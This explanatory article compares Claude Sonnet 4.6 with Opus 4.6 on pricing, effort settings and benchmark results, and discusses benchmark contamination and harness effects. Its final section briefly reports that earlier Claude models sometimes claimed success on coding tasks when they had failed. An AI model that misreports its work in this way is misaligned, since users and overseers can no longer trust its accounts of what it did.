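# Claude Sonnet 4.6: How Close It Came to Opus 4.6, and at What Cost

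## What did Anthropic release, and what did it claim?

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. The American company Anthropic released it as its mid-range model on 17 February 2026, twelve days after Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. Sonnet 4.6 drew attention because Anthropic placed it close to the more expensive Opus 4.6 in capability while charging the same as for the previous Sonnet, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

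A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. It can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a Claude token is about 3.5 characters of English, so a million tokens is very roughly 600,000 words. Input tokens are what the model reads, including the question, any attached documents and the results from its tools. Output tokens are what it writes, including the reasoning it does before it answers, of which a user may see only a summary. Developers who call the model from their own programs pay Anthropic by the token. Subscribers to Anthropic's apps do not, but their tokens count against a usage limit.

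### The Sonnet and Opus lines

The model names date from March 2024, when Anthropic introduced Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, listed "in ascending order of capability" in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). Customers could choose the balance of intelligence, speed and cost they wanted. The independent developer Willison (2024), in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, described the models as three sizes, with Opus the largest.

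Anthropic releases new Sonnet and Opus models on different dates, which matters for any comparison between them. It launched Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, claiming large advances in coding and autonomous work (Nolan, 2025, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* called it "the best coding model in the world". Opus 4.5 followed on 24 November 2025, according to *Claude Opus 4.5* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks models and their scores. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February (Epoch AI, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*).

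Anthropic updated Opus twice between the releases of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. When Sonnet 4.6 came out, Sonnet 4.5 was nearly five months old and Opus 4.6 was less than two weeks old. Part of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was therefore due to age, and any new Sonnet would be expected to close some of it. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* that the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 had reliable knowledge up to August 2025, compared with May 2025 for Opus 4.6.

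### The wording of the claim

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that Sonnet 4.6 "approaches Opus-level intelligence" at a price that makes it practical for far more tasks. It also claimed that Sonnet now offered performance that had previously required "reaching for an Opus-class model", including on "real-world, economically valuable ...".

Anthropic did not specify an Opus model in either sentence. Willison took the company to mean November's Opus 4.5. That reading is plausible because the announcement compares users' preferences for Sonnet 4.6 with their preferences for Opus 4.5, and its phrase about what work *previously* required suggests an earlier model. The trade press was less exact. ITPro's *Anthropic promises ‘Opus-level’ reasoning with new Claude Sonnet 4.6 model* described results once possible only with the Opus family, then listed the new model's price alongside that of Opus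 4.6.

Opus 4.6 is the fairer comparison. It cost no more than Opus 4.5, so a customer choosing between Sonnet and an Opus model in late February had little reason to consider the older one. Anthropic also made this comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tested abilities and safety. The company wrote that Sonnet 4.6 "approached or matched" Opus 4.6 in several evaluations and exceeded it on some specific measures, but that its performance was "generally below" that of Opus 4.6.

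Anthropic relied on its description of Sonnet 4.6 as "generally below" Opus 4.6 when deciding how much to test it. Opus 4.6 had gone through a comprehensive assessment under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for testing and guarding models with dangerous abilities. Sonnet 4.6 needed only a preliminary assessment because it did not go beyond Opus 4.6. The company thus had a reason to emphasize how close the models were when selling Sonnet, and that Sonnet was weaker when deciding how much to test. Both descriptions can be true, since a model can trail another slightly on most tests and match it on several.

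Further down in the announcement, Anthropic qualified this claim by saying that Opus 4.6 was still "the strongest option for tasks that demand the deepest reasoning". Its examples were refactoring a codebase (reorganising a large program without changing what it does), coordinating several AI agents in one workflow, and problems "where getting it just right is paramount". An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a file editor. The last example is vague, since it might also cover office work such as an accountant's spreadsheets. Still, the claim and the qualification together give a testable prediction that Sonnet 4.6 should come close to Opus 4.6 on office work and fall further behind on problems that need long or difficult reasoning.

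### The new default

Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 the default model on its Free and Pro plans, both in the claude.ai chat application and in Claude Cowork, its product for delegating longer tasks. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Launches Claude Sonnet 4.6 as Default Model* (2026) described it as the new default for free and paid users alike, which is a little broad, because Anthropic named only Free and Pro and said the model was available on the other plans. Free users also gained some features on release day, including the ability to have Claude create files.

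Sonnet 4.6 was the default model for Free and Pro users for about four and a half months. Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026) reported that Sonnet 5 replaced it on 30 June 2026. Developers can still call Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's documentation page, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, now classes it as "legacy" and gives 17 February 2027 as its earliest retirement date.

### Adaptive thinking and effort

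How good Sonnet 4.6 is depends a good deal on how much it is allowed to write, and here two settings come in.

Earlier Claude models had extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Developers could only turn it on or off. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model determines for each request whether longer reasoning would help and how much to do. Sonnet 4.6 supports both modes.

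The other setting is effort, which first appeared with Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presented it as a way to either save time and money or get the most capability. On Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 it has four levels: low, medium, high and max. Effort is easy to confuse with thinking. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page for users of the apps, effort controls how thorough every response is, while the thinking switch controls whether the model works through its reasoning first.

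According to Anthropic's developer page *Effort*, the effort setting affects all the tokens the model produces, including its reasoning, visible answer and tool calls. At low effort, the model tends to combine several operations into one tool call and start without preamble. At higher effort, it may explain its plan, call tools more often and write a detailed summary of its changes. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model still thinks about hard problems at low effort, but less than at higher levels. Two tasks at the same setting can therefore differ widely in cost.

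Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives a rough idea of how much lower effort settings reduce output. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Opus 4.6 produced 23% fewer output tokens at medium effort than at max and 40% fewer at low, but its score also fell.

Sonnet 4.6 runs at high effort by default, but Anthropic recommends medium for most applications. Anthropic describes max effort as having "no constraints on token spending" and intended for tasks that need the highest capability.

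### How Anthropic produced the scores

Anthropic nevertheless took most of its published scores at max effort. The system card for Sonnet 4.6 gives the standard procedure as adaptive thinking, max effort and an average over 10 trials. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 in the same way but with five trials. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so averaging gives a steadier figure, which estimates how well a typical attempt goes rather than the best of ten. Averaging does not bring the figure closer to everyday use, and a company that runs Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, as Anthropic advises, may not get the published result.

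Running below maximum effort may not lower scores much. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better at high effort than at max. The published scores show roughly what each model can do with little limit on its effort. ITPro quoted Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, praising how Sonnet 4.6 "keeps improving the higher you push the effort settings".

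Some tests departed from the procedure. Anthropic ran Sonnet 4.6 on Terminal-Bench with thinking off, though Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking there. It ran CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws in software, at default effort and without the usual thinking mode. Some tests had only three or five runs. For the programming test SWE-bench Verified, the Sonnet card lists 25 trials in a footnote but 10 in the main text. This discrepancy probably matters little to the average, but it leaves the average's precision unclear.

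The older models are harder to compare with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5 has no effort setting, so the scores listed for it in the same table cannot be max-effort scores. Opus 4.5 has the setting, but Anthropic tested it at high effort, usually with its thinking capped at 64,000 tokens. Some of the improvement between generations may therefore come from using more tokens.

Averaging also cannot remove what Anthropic calls contamination. Many test questions are available online, and a model trained on them may repeat memorised answers. Anthropic tries to filter such material out. It ran most of the tests itself, and outside organisations ran some.

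### The share of the gap closed

To say that Sonnet 4.6 "approaches" Opus 4.6 is to say something about a distance, and a raw score does not give one. A simple ratio does, for any test that all three models have taken:

Share of the gap closed = (Sonnet 4.6 − Sonnet 4.5) / (Opus 4.6 − Sonnet 4.5)

The lower line is Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.5, and the upper line is how much of that lead Sonnet 4.6 made up. A result of 0% means Sonnet 4.6 scored the same as Sonnet 4.5, and 100% means it matched Opus 4.6. Anything above 100% means Sonnet 4.6, the cheaper model, scored higher than Opus 4.6.

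On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a set of 500 real programming problems, Anthropic reports 79.6% for Sonnet 4.6, 77.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 therefore closed (79.6 − 77.2) / (80.8 − 77.2), or 67%, of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 solved about 18 more problems than Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6 solved about 12 more.

Because the gap is so narrow, small changes in score move the share a lot. It would have been 81% if Sonnet 4.6 had scored half a point higher and 53% if it had scored half a point lower. The uneven treatment of Sonnet 4.5 also biases the share upward, because an unduly low score for Sonnet 4.5 raises the share whenever Sonnet 4.6 scores between the other two models. For example, if Sonnet 4.5 would have gained one point had it been free to spend as much as the newer models, the numerator and denominator would each shrink by one,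 to 1.4 / 2.6, and the share would drop to 54%.

The ratio also doesn't show how large the remaining gap is. Closing 67% of a 3.6-point gap leaves Sonnet 4.6 about one point behind Opus 4.6, which few users would notice. If Opus 4.6 had led Sonnet 4.5 by 50 points on a test, closing 67% of that gap would leave Sonnet 4.6 almost 17 points behind.

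## What did the unchanged price mean, and how much cheaper than Opus was it?

Sonnet 4.6's list price stayed at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25, so Sonnet 4.6 was 40% cheaper per token for any mix of input and output.

The prices in the table come from *Pricing*, Anthropic's reference page for developers. The table includes Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, because a common mistake about Sonnet 4.6's price stems from that model.

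| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Sonnet 4.6's price as a share of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | $3 | $15 | 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 | $5 | $25 | 60% |
| Opus 4.1 | $15 | $75 | 20% |

### The "one-fifth" error

Some accounts of the launch made the saving look much larger than 40%. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's flagship Opus models cost $15/$75, "five times the Sonnet price". It then compared Sonnet 4.6's test scores with those of Opus 4.6 and concluded that Sonnet matched or beat models that "cost five times as much to run".

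Those prices had been correct until the previous November. In August 2025, Anthropic's public *Pricing* page listed Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Opus 3 at $15/$75. Anthropic then released Opus 4.5 on 24 November at $5/$25, which The Decoder reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds*. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, called the new price "a big relief" and thought it kept Opus a little more competitive with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at $1.25/$10 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at $2/$12. Anthropic kept the price at $5/$25 when it released Opus 4.6 in February, so Sonnet 4.6 cost three fifths as much as Opus 4.6. VentureBeat's figure was twelve weeks out of date and had never applied to Opus 4.6.

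The mistake makes the saving look six times as large as it was. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Sonnet 4.6 saved $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At the old Opus price, the savings would have been $12 and $60. VentureBeat gave the example of a company whose AI agent processes 10 million tokens a day. If all of them were input tokens, the company would pay $30 a day for Sonnet 4.6, $50 for Opus 4.6, and $150 at the old Opus price.

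"One-fifth" was right only for customers still using Opus 4.1, which Anthropic sold at $15/$75 until it retired the model on 5 August 2026. They could cut their price per token by 80% by switching to Sonnet 4.6. But they could also cut it by two thirds by switching to Opus 4.6, which was newer and stronger than Opus 4.1. Of the $12 they would save on each million input tokens by switching to Sonnet, $10 was already available from the November price cut.

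The error also appears in reference works. The Longterm Wiki's entry on Sonnet 4.6 says the model matches Opus-class performance "at one-fifth the cost", although a table in the same entry gives the input price of Opus 4.6 as $5.

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, used the correct prices in *Claude Sonnet 4.6: Everything You Need to Know* (2026) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion from VentureBeat. It wrote that the range of uses for which Sonnet made more sense than Opus was "narrower than ever". This seems right as far as price goes. When Opus cost five times as much, Sonnet could be noticeably weaker, or use far more tokens, and still be better value. Now that Opus costs only two thirds more, there is much less room for either.

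### The cost of a request

Anthropic charges a developer for the tokens in both the request and the response:

Cost of a request = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

For example, a request with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would have about 40 web pages of input, based on Anthropic's estimate of 2,500 tokens for an average web page.

Sonnet 4.6: (100,000 × $3 + 10,000 × $15) / 1,000,000 = $0.30 + $0.15 = $0.45

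Opus 4.6: (100,000 × $5 + 10,000 × $25) / 1,000,000 = $0.50 + $0.25 = $0.75

Sonnet 4.5 also comes to $0.45. Opus 4.1 comes to $2.25, five times as much, which is the comparison VentureBeat was in effect making.

Output makes up one eleventh of the tokens in this example but a third of the cost, because an output token costs five times as much as an input token on all of these models. Longer reasoning can therefore raise the bill quickly. The 40% saving assumes that Sonnet and Opus use the same number of tokens, but Sonnet 4.6 often used more.

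Input is easier to compare because the same document should produce about the same number of tokens on Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. All three came out before Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, with Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

### Discounts and surcharges

Few large customers pay list price for everything. Anthropic discounts work that can wait and text the model has already processed, and it charges extra to keep processing in the United States. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page still listed the same rules and the same $3/$15 price for Sonnet 4.6, although newer Sonnet models cost less.

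Each of these rules multiplies the prices of both 4.6 models by the same factor, so Sonnet stays 40% cheaper. The next table applies the rules one at a time to the request above.

| Condition | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| List price | $0.450 | $0.750 |
| Batch processing | $0.225 | $0.375 |
| First request, storing 90,000 input tokens for five minutes | $0.518 | $0.863 |
| Later request, reusing those 90,000 tokens | $0.207 | $0.345 |
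| Processing in the United States only | $0.495 | $0.825 |

With batch processing, a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, and Anthropic halves the price of both input and output. That brings Opus 4.6 down to $2.50/$12.50, which is 17% less than Sonnet 4.6 costs on demand. This would suit a company with thousands of contracts to summarise by the end of the week. The discount doesn't help an agent much, because an agent needs the result of one step before it can take the next. Anthropic's own hosted service for running agents has no batch mode for this reason.

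Prompt caching matters more for agents, because each request an agent makes normally includes the instructions, documents and conversation so far. Caching lets Anthropic store that repeated text so the model doesn't have to process it again each time. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Each reuse then costs a tenth of the normal input price, which is $0.30 per million tokens on Sonnet 4.6. Five-minute storage saves money after one reuse, and one-hour storage after two.

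Suppose an agent makes ten requests within a few minutes and each contains the same 100,000 tokens. Without caching, the input costs $3.00 on Sonnet 4.6 and $5.00 on Opus 4.6. With caching, the customer pays once to store it and nine times to reuse it, for a total of about $0.65 on Sonnet and $1.08 on Opus, so Opus with caching costs less than Sonnet without it.

The surcharge for running a model only on computers in the United States is smaller. Since February 2026, Anthropic has let developers require this for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models, at 1.1 times the normal price for every kind of token. Sonnet 4.5 never had the option on Anthropic's own service. Other companies' cloud services have their own regional pricing rules. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from May, lists Sonnet 4.6 at $3.60/$18 on Amazon's cloud for US government work, 20% above the standard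 price.

Some charges are the same for both models, which narrows the relative gap. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each. If the example request involved 20 searches, both bills would rise by $0.20, to $0.65 for Sonnet and $0.95 for Opus, before counting the text that the searches returned. Sonnet would then be about 32% cheaper.

Opus 4.6 also had a fast mode, which produced output up to 2.5 times as fast at $30/$150, six times the normal price. Sonnet 4.6 had no equivalent. Large customers can negotiate volume discounts with Anthropic, so for some of them the ratio of Sonnet's price to Opus's may have differed from three to five.

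### The premium for long prompts

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 could each take in up to a million tokens at once, but for the first few weeks Anthropic offered requests over 200,000 tokens only as a beta feature and also charged extra for them. Its announcement of Sonnet 4.6 therefore gave the price as "starting at $3/$15".

Anthropic priced these longer requests at $10/$37.50 for Opus 4.6, twice the normal input price and one and a half times the normal output price. *How Much Does Claude Sonnet 4.6 Really Cost?* (Innocent, 2026), a guide published by the software company Apidog the day after the launch, gave $6/$22.50 for Sonnet 4.6. The guide is a secondary source, but its figures are consistent with Anthropic's Opus pricing because they apply the same two multipliers to Sonnet's list price.

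Once a request crossed the threshold, the higher rates applied to all of it. On Sonnet 4.6, a request with 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens cost $0.75, while one with 201,000 input tokens and the same output cost $1.43. Developers using either model had good reason to split or summarise long documents to stay under the threshold.

Anthropic dropped the premium on 13 March 2026, 24 days after it released Sonnet 4.6. That day's release notes say the million-token window left beta for both models "at standard pricing". Anthropic's announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, explained that a request of 900,000 tokens would cost the same per token as one of 9,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops the surcharge for million-token context windows* described the old premium as up to 100%, which matches the doubled input price. Willison (2026), in a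 post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, was surprised by the change because competitors still charged more for long prompts. Google did so above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI above 272,000 for GPT-5.4.

The cut was substantial for long documents. The price of a request with 300,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens fell from about $2.03 to $1.05 on Sonnet 4.6, and from about $3.38 to $1.75 on Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 was still 40% cheaper than Opus 4.6, but its advantage over Sonnet 4.5 grew. Anthropic left Sonnet 4.5's million-token window in beta in March and withdrew it on 30 April. After that, customers could send prompts of more than 200,000 tokens to Sonnet 4.6 at the ordinary rate, but could not send them to Sonnet 4.5 at any price.

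### What subscribers paid

Subscribers to Anthropic's apps pay a flat fee. In August 2025 Anthropic offered a free plan and a Pro plan, which cost $20 a month or $200 for a year paid in advance. The Max plan started at $100 a month and allowed five or twenty times as much use per session as Pro. Pro still cost $20 a month when Sonnet 4.6 came out, according to *Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 Closes the Gap*. The software company ScreenApp (2026), which tried the plans between January and March, reported that the two versions of Max cost $100 and $200 a month.

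At list price, $20 would buy 44 Sonnet 4.6 requests of the size worked out above, or 26 Opus 4.6 requests. A Pro subscriber pays $20 however much they use, up to the plan's limits, and the choice of model can affect how soon they reach those limits.

Subscribers also benefited from the November price cut, through higher usage limits. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the separate caps on Opus for everyone whose plan included it. It also raised the overall limits for Max and Team Premium users, giving them "roughly the same number of Opus tokens" as they previously had with Sonnet. Those users had less reason to ration Opus and fall back on Sonnet. However, the new limits were specific to Opus 4.5, and Anthropic expected to adjust them for later models, so they may have been different for Opus 4.6.

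## How close did it come in programming?

On most of Anthropic's programming tests, Sonnet 4.6 scored above Sonnet 4.5 and below Opus 4.6. The gap with Opus ranged from about one percentage point on fixing Python programs to seven on finding the cause of a software failure. Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus on one test of tool use, but only when Opus ran at max effort.

The table gives the scores that Anthropic published, as percentages, with the share of the gap closed.

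| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.2 | 79.6 | 80.8 | 67% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 51.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 56% |
| OpenRCA | 12.9 | 27.9 | 34.9 | 68% |
| MCP-Atlas | 43.8 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 111% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 86.2 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 96% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 98.0 | 97.9 | 99.3 | −8% |

The last three rows involve little programming, but a coding agent needs the same skill in calling tools and using what they return.

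### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix a fault or add a feature in an existing program. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the problems come from 12 open-source Python projects whose developers have already solved them. The model gets the text of the original issue and the code as it stood before the fix. After it writes a change, the grading program runs two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the developers' fix and should now pass, and the other already passed and should still pass if the change broke nothing else. The model must pass every test to solve the problem.

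Opus 4.6 solved about six more of the 500 problems than Sonnet 4.6 in an average run. The difference stayed the same when Anthropic told each model to use its tools more than 100 times if possible, write its own tests first and look for the root cause. With the new instructions, Sonnet rose to 80.2% and Opus to 81.4%, a gain of 0.6 points each. On a companion test of 300 problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet scored 75.9% and Opus 77.8%, again a difference of about six problems.

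This is weaker evidence of parity than it looks. Sonnet 4.5 was already within 18 problems of Opus 4.6, so a new Sonnet was unlikely to end up far behind. Opus 4.6 had not improved on Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. When models that differ noticeably elsewhere all score about 80%, the test has probably run out of problems that separate them.

Six days after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI published evidence that many of the remaining problems were faulty. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the problem descriptions leave out.

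That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the test. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above Opus 4.6. The true limit could be lower, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems. A model could also score above the limit, because it can sometimes pass a faulty problem by guessing what the tests require or by remembering the problem.

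The models may well have remembered some answers, because the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to the astronomy package Astropy, along with the file it was in and the exact wording of a comment in the code. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on the test. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in this, since a contaminated test can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI also found contamination in its own models, and it published examples that others can check.

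Academic researchers have found much the same. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested four models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the problems for each model. The signs ranged from naming the right file to reproducing the fix. They then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewording the problems, without changing what the programs did. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same disguises did not lower scores on problems published after the models' release, which suggests that scores fell because the models lost familiar cues, not because the work became harder. They tested no Claude model, so the size of the effect on Sonnet 4.6 is unknown.

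*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release notes for the later Opus 4.7 describe screening the SWE-bench tests for signs of memorisation and leaving flagged problems out of the headline scores. If Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 have memorised roughly the same fixes, contamination raises both scores and hides part of the difference between them, because problems that both models can recall don't show which is better at programming.

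Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that the score from a single run could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If the Claude models vary by about that much, averaging 10 runs reduces the uncertainty to about half a point, so Opus's lead of 1.2 points is probably real. But if each model took the whole test only once, Sonnet would win more than a quarter of the time.

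SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of longer programming tasks that OpenAI had recommended, was the obvious replacement, but it had faults too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision that repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. By then the best systems could solve almost all of them.

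### Terminal-Bench and a reversed result

Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaves more room for improvement. The model types commands into a computer's terminal, reads the output and continues until it considers the job finished. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on this version of the benchmark, describes 89 tasks based on real work, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution and a set of tests.

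Sonnet 4.6 closed a little over half the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, finishing 6.3 points behind Opus, or between five and six tasks. The comparison is uneven because only Opus ran with thinking on. (The summary table in Sonnet's system card labels its run "default thinking", but the text and the chart both describe it as run without thinking.) Anthropic also ran each task five times on Sonnet and 15 times on Opus. Sonnet's score without thinking falls between Opus's scores at medium effort (61.1%) and low effort (55.1%). Sonnet might have come closer with thinking on, but it might also have run out of time more often, since the tasks have time limits.

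By contrast, Sonnet 4.6 led on Artificial Analysis' own terminal test, Terminal-Bench Hard, scoring 53% to Opus 4.6's 46%. Both models used adaptive thinking at max effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test had 44 tasks from an older, August 2025 collection. They included installing Windows XP, navigating an unseen maze and modernising a program in COBOL, a language from 1959. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times.

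Sonnet's lead is therefore about nine successes in 132 attempts. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of roughly four to eight points, depending on how similar the results of the three attempts at each task are. Chance alone could explain the seven-point lead. Anthropic's test, on which Opus leads, used more tasks and many more attempts, but 89 tasks is still a small sample of what people do at a terminal.

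If the reversal is more than chance, the harness did not cause it, because both testers used the same one, Terminus 2. A harness is the software that gives a model its task, runs its commands and returns the results. A different harness could easily have changed the order, though. Anthropic measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex at 57.5% in Terminus 2 and 64.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness, a larger difference than the one between Sonnet and Opus. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found that accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points when the same OpenAI model was moved from Codex to Terminus 2 on a corrected version of the test. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the time limit had caused the drop. Some models are less sensitive. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the later Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task in 45 of its normal result under every change of settings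 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool.

The two tests used different tasks, and some of those in Anthropic's test were faulty. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. This suggests that large differences between models are reliable, but two neighbours in the ranking, such as Sonnet and Opus, could still swap places.

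Artificial Analysis also stopped each attempt after 100 steps or a million input tokens. It saw no consistent effect of these limits on scores and thought they mostly cut off models stuck in a loop. But it allowed more steps and dropped the token limit when it moved to Terminal-Bench 2.1 in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the new tasks as more robust and better at separating the leading models.

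Processor power and memory can matter as much as any of this. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic engineering post, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources. The score was six points higher with the largest allowance than with the smallest, a difference almost as large as Opus's lead over Sonnet. Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra capacity mainly prevented spurious failures, such as when a task briefly exceeded its memory limit. Beyond that, it helped agents solve problems they had previously failed.

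Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the same computing resources, the recommended amount with a ceiling at three times that, so Opus's lead didn't come from a better machine. Equal machines can still favour one model, because a model that tends to install large software packages will fail more often on a small computer than one that writes short scripts. The developers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0.

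Thinking is the most obvious explanation for Sonnet's better showing in Artificial Analysis's test, because Sonnet used it only there. But it can explain only part of the result. Opus used thinking in both tests and still scored 19 points lower in Artificial Analysis's than in the other test, while Sonnet scored six points lower. Something about the older tasks or the conditions must have been harder for Opus. Together, the two results support the narrower claim that Sonnet 4.6 was close enough to Opus 4.6 at terminal work for the details of the test to decide which came first.

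### Finding the cause of a failure

Among the programming tests, Opus kept its clearest lead on OpenRCA. The model must use records from a large computer system that has broken down to identify which component failed, when the failure began and why. The test has 335 failures from a telecom company, a bank and an online marketplace, with 68.5 gigabytes of logs and other data.

Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled Sonnet 4.5's score and scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5, which got 26.9%. Opus 4.6 identified the full cause in 117 cases, about 23 more than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 closed almost exactly the same share of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as it did on SWE-bench Verified. It still trails Opus 4.6 by seven points here instead of one, because Sonnet 4.5 was so far behind at this work.

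Both models ran at high effort, so this comparison is fairer than the one on Terminal-Bench. Sonnet scored slightly lower at max effort, at 26.4%. Anthropic averaged only three runs, and it called the test "a simplified proxy" because few of the cases involve long chains of services that depend on one another. Opus's lead might be larger on those harder cases, but OpenRCA has too few of them to tell.

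### Using tools and following rules

MCP-Atlas tests whether a model can work with outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. The model has to find the right tools, call them in a sensible order, handle errors and combine the results into an answer.

Sonnet 4.6 beat Opus 4.6 here by 1.8 points when both ran at max effort. At high effort, Opus scored 62.7%, 1.4 points above Sonnet's max-effort score. Anthropic listed the lower Opus score in its main table to avoid "cherry-picking", since it reported max effort for the other tests. With the higher score, Sonnet closed 93% of the gap instead of 111%. Either way, the two models scored about the same, and the difference between them was smaller than Sonnet's 17.5-point improvement over its predecessor.

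τ²-bench, from the software company Sierra, tests the model as a customer service agent that talks to a simulated customer, uses a company's systems and has to follow its rules. On the retail part, which covers orders and returns, Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.5 and practically matched Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that it had caught up with Opus 4.6 at this kind of routine work.

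The telecom part adds very little to the comparison. The agent guides customers through repairs, such as getting mobile data working again, and the customers carry out some of the steps themselves. Sonnet 4.5 had already scored 98.0%, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.9%. The share of the gap closed is therefore negative, but the whole gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is only one or two of the 114 tasks that Artificial Analysis counts in this part. Anthropic left out a third part, on airline bookings, because loopholes in its rules had not been fixed.

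### What programmers preferred

All of these tests check whether the result is right, but not whether the code is tidy or the model is tiresome to work with. To assess those qualities, Anthropic asked people who used the models in Claude Code, and found in early testing that they preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time and to Opus 4.5 59% of the time.

Neither figure compares Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave no figure for how users rated Opus 4.6 against any of the other models. These numbers therefore cannot show which of the two models programmers would have chosen.

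Users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.5 more often than not, even though Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and MCP-Atlas. Their reasons help explain why preference and test scores can diverge. They found that Sonnet 4.6 followed instructions better than Opus 4.5, built fewer needlessly complicated solutions and less often claimed success when it had failed. They also found that it read the surrounding code more carefully than Sonnet 4.5 before changing it, and reused shared logic instead of duplicating it.

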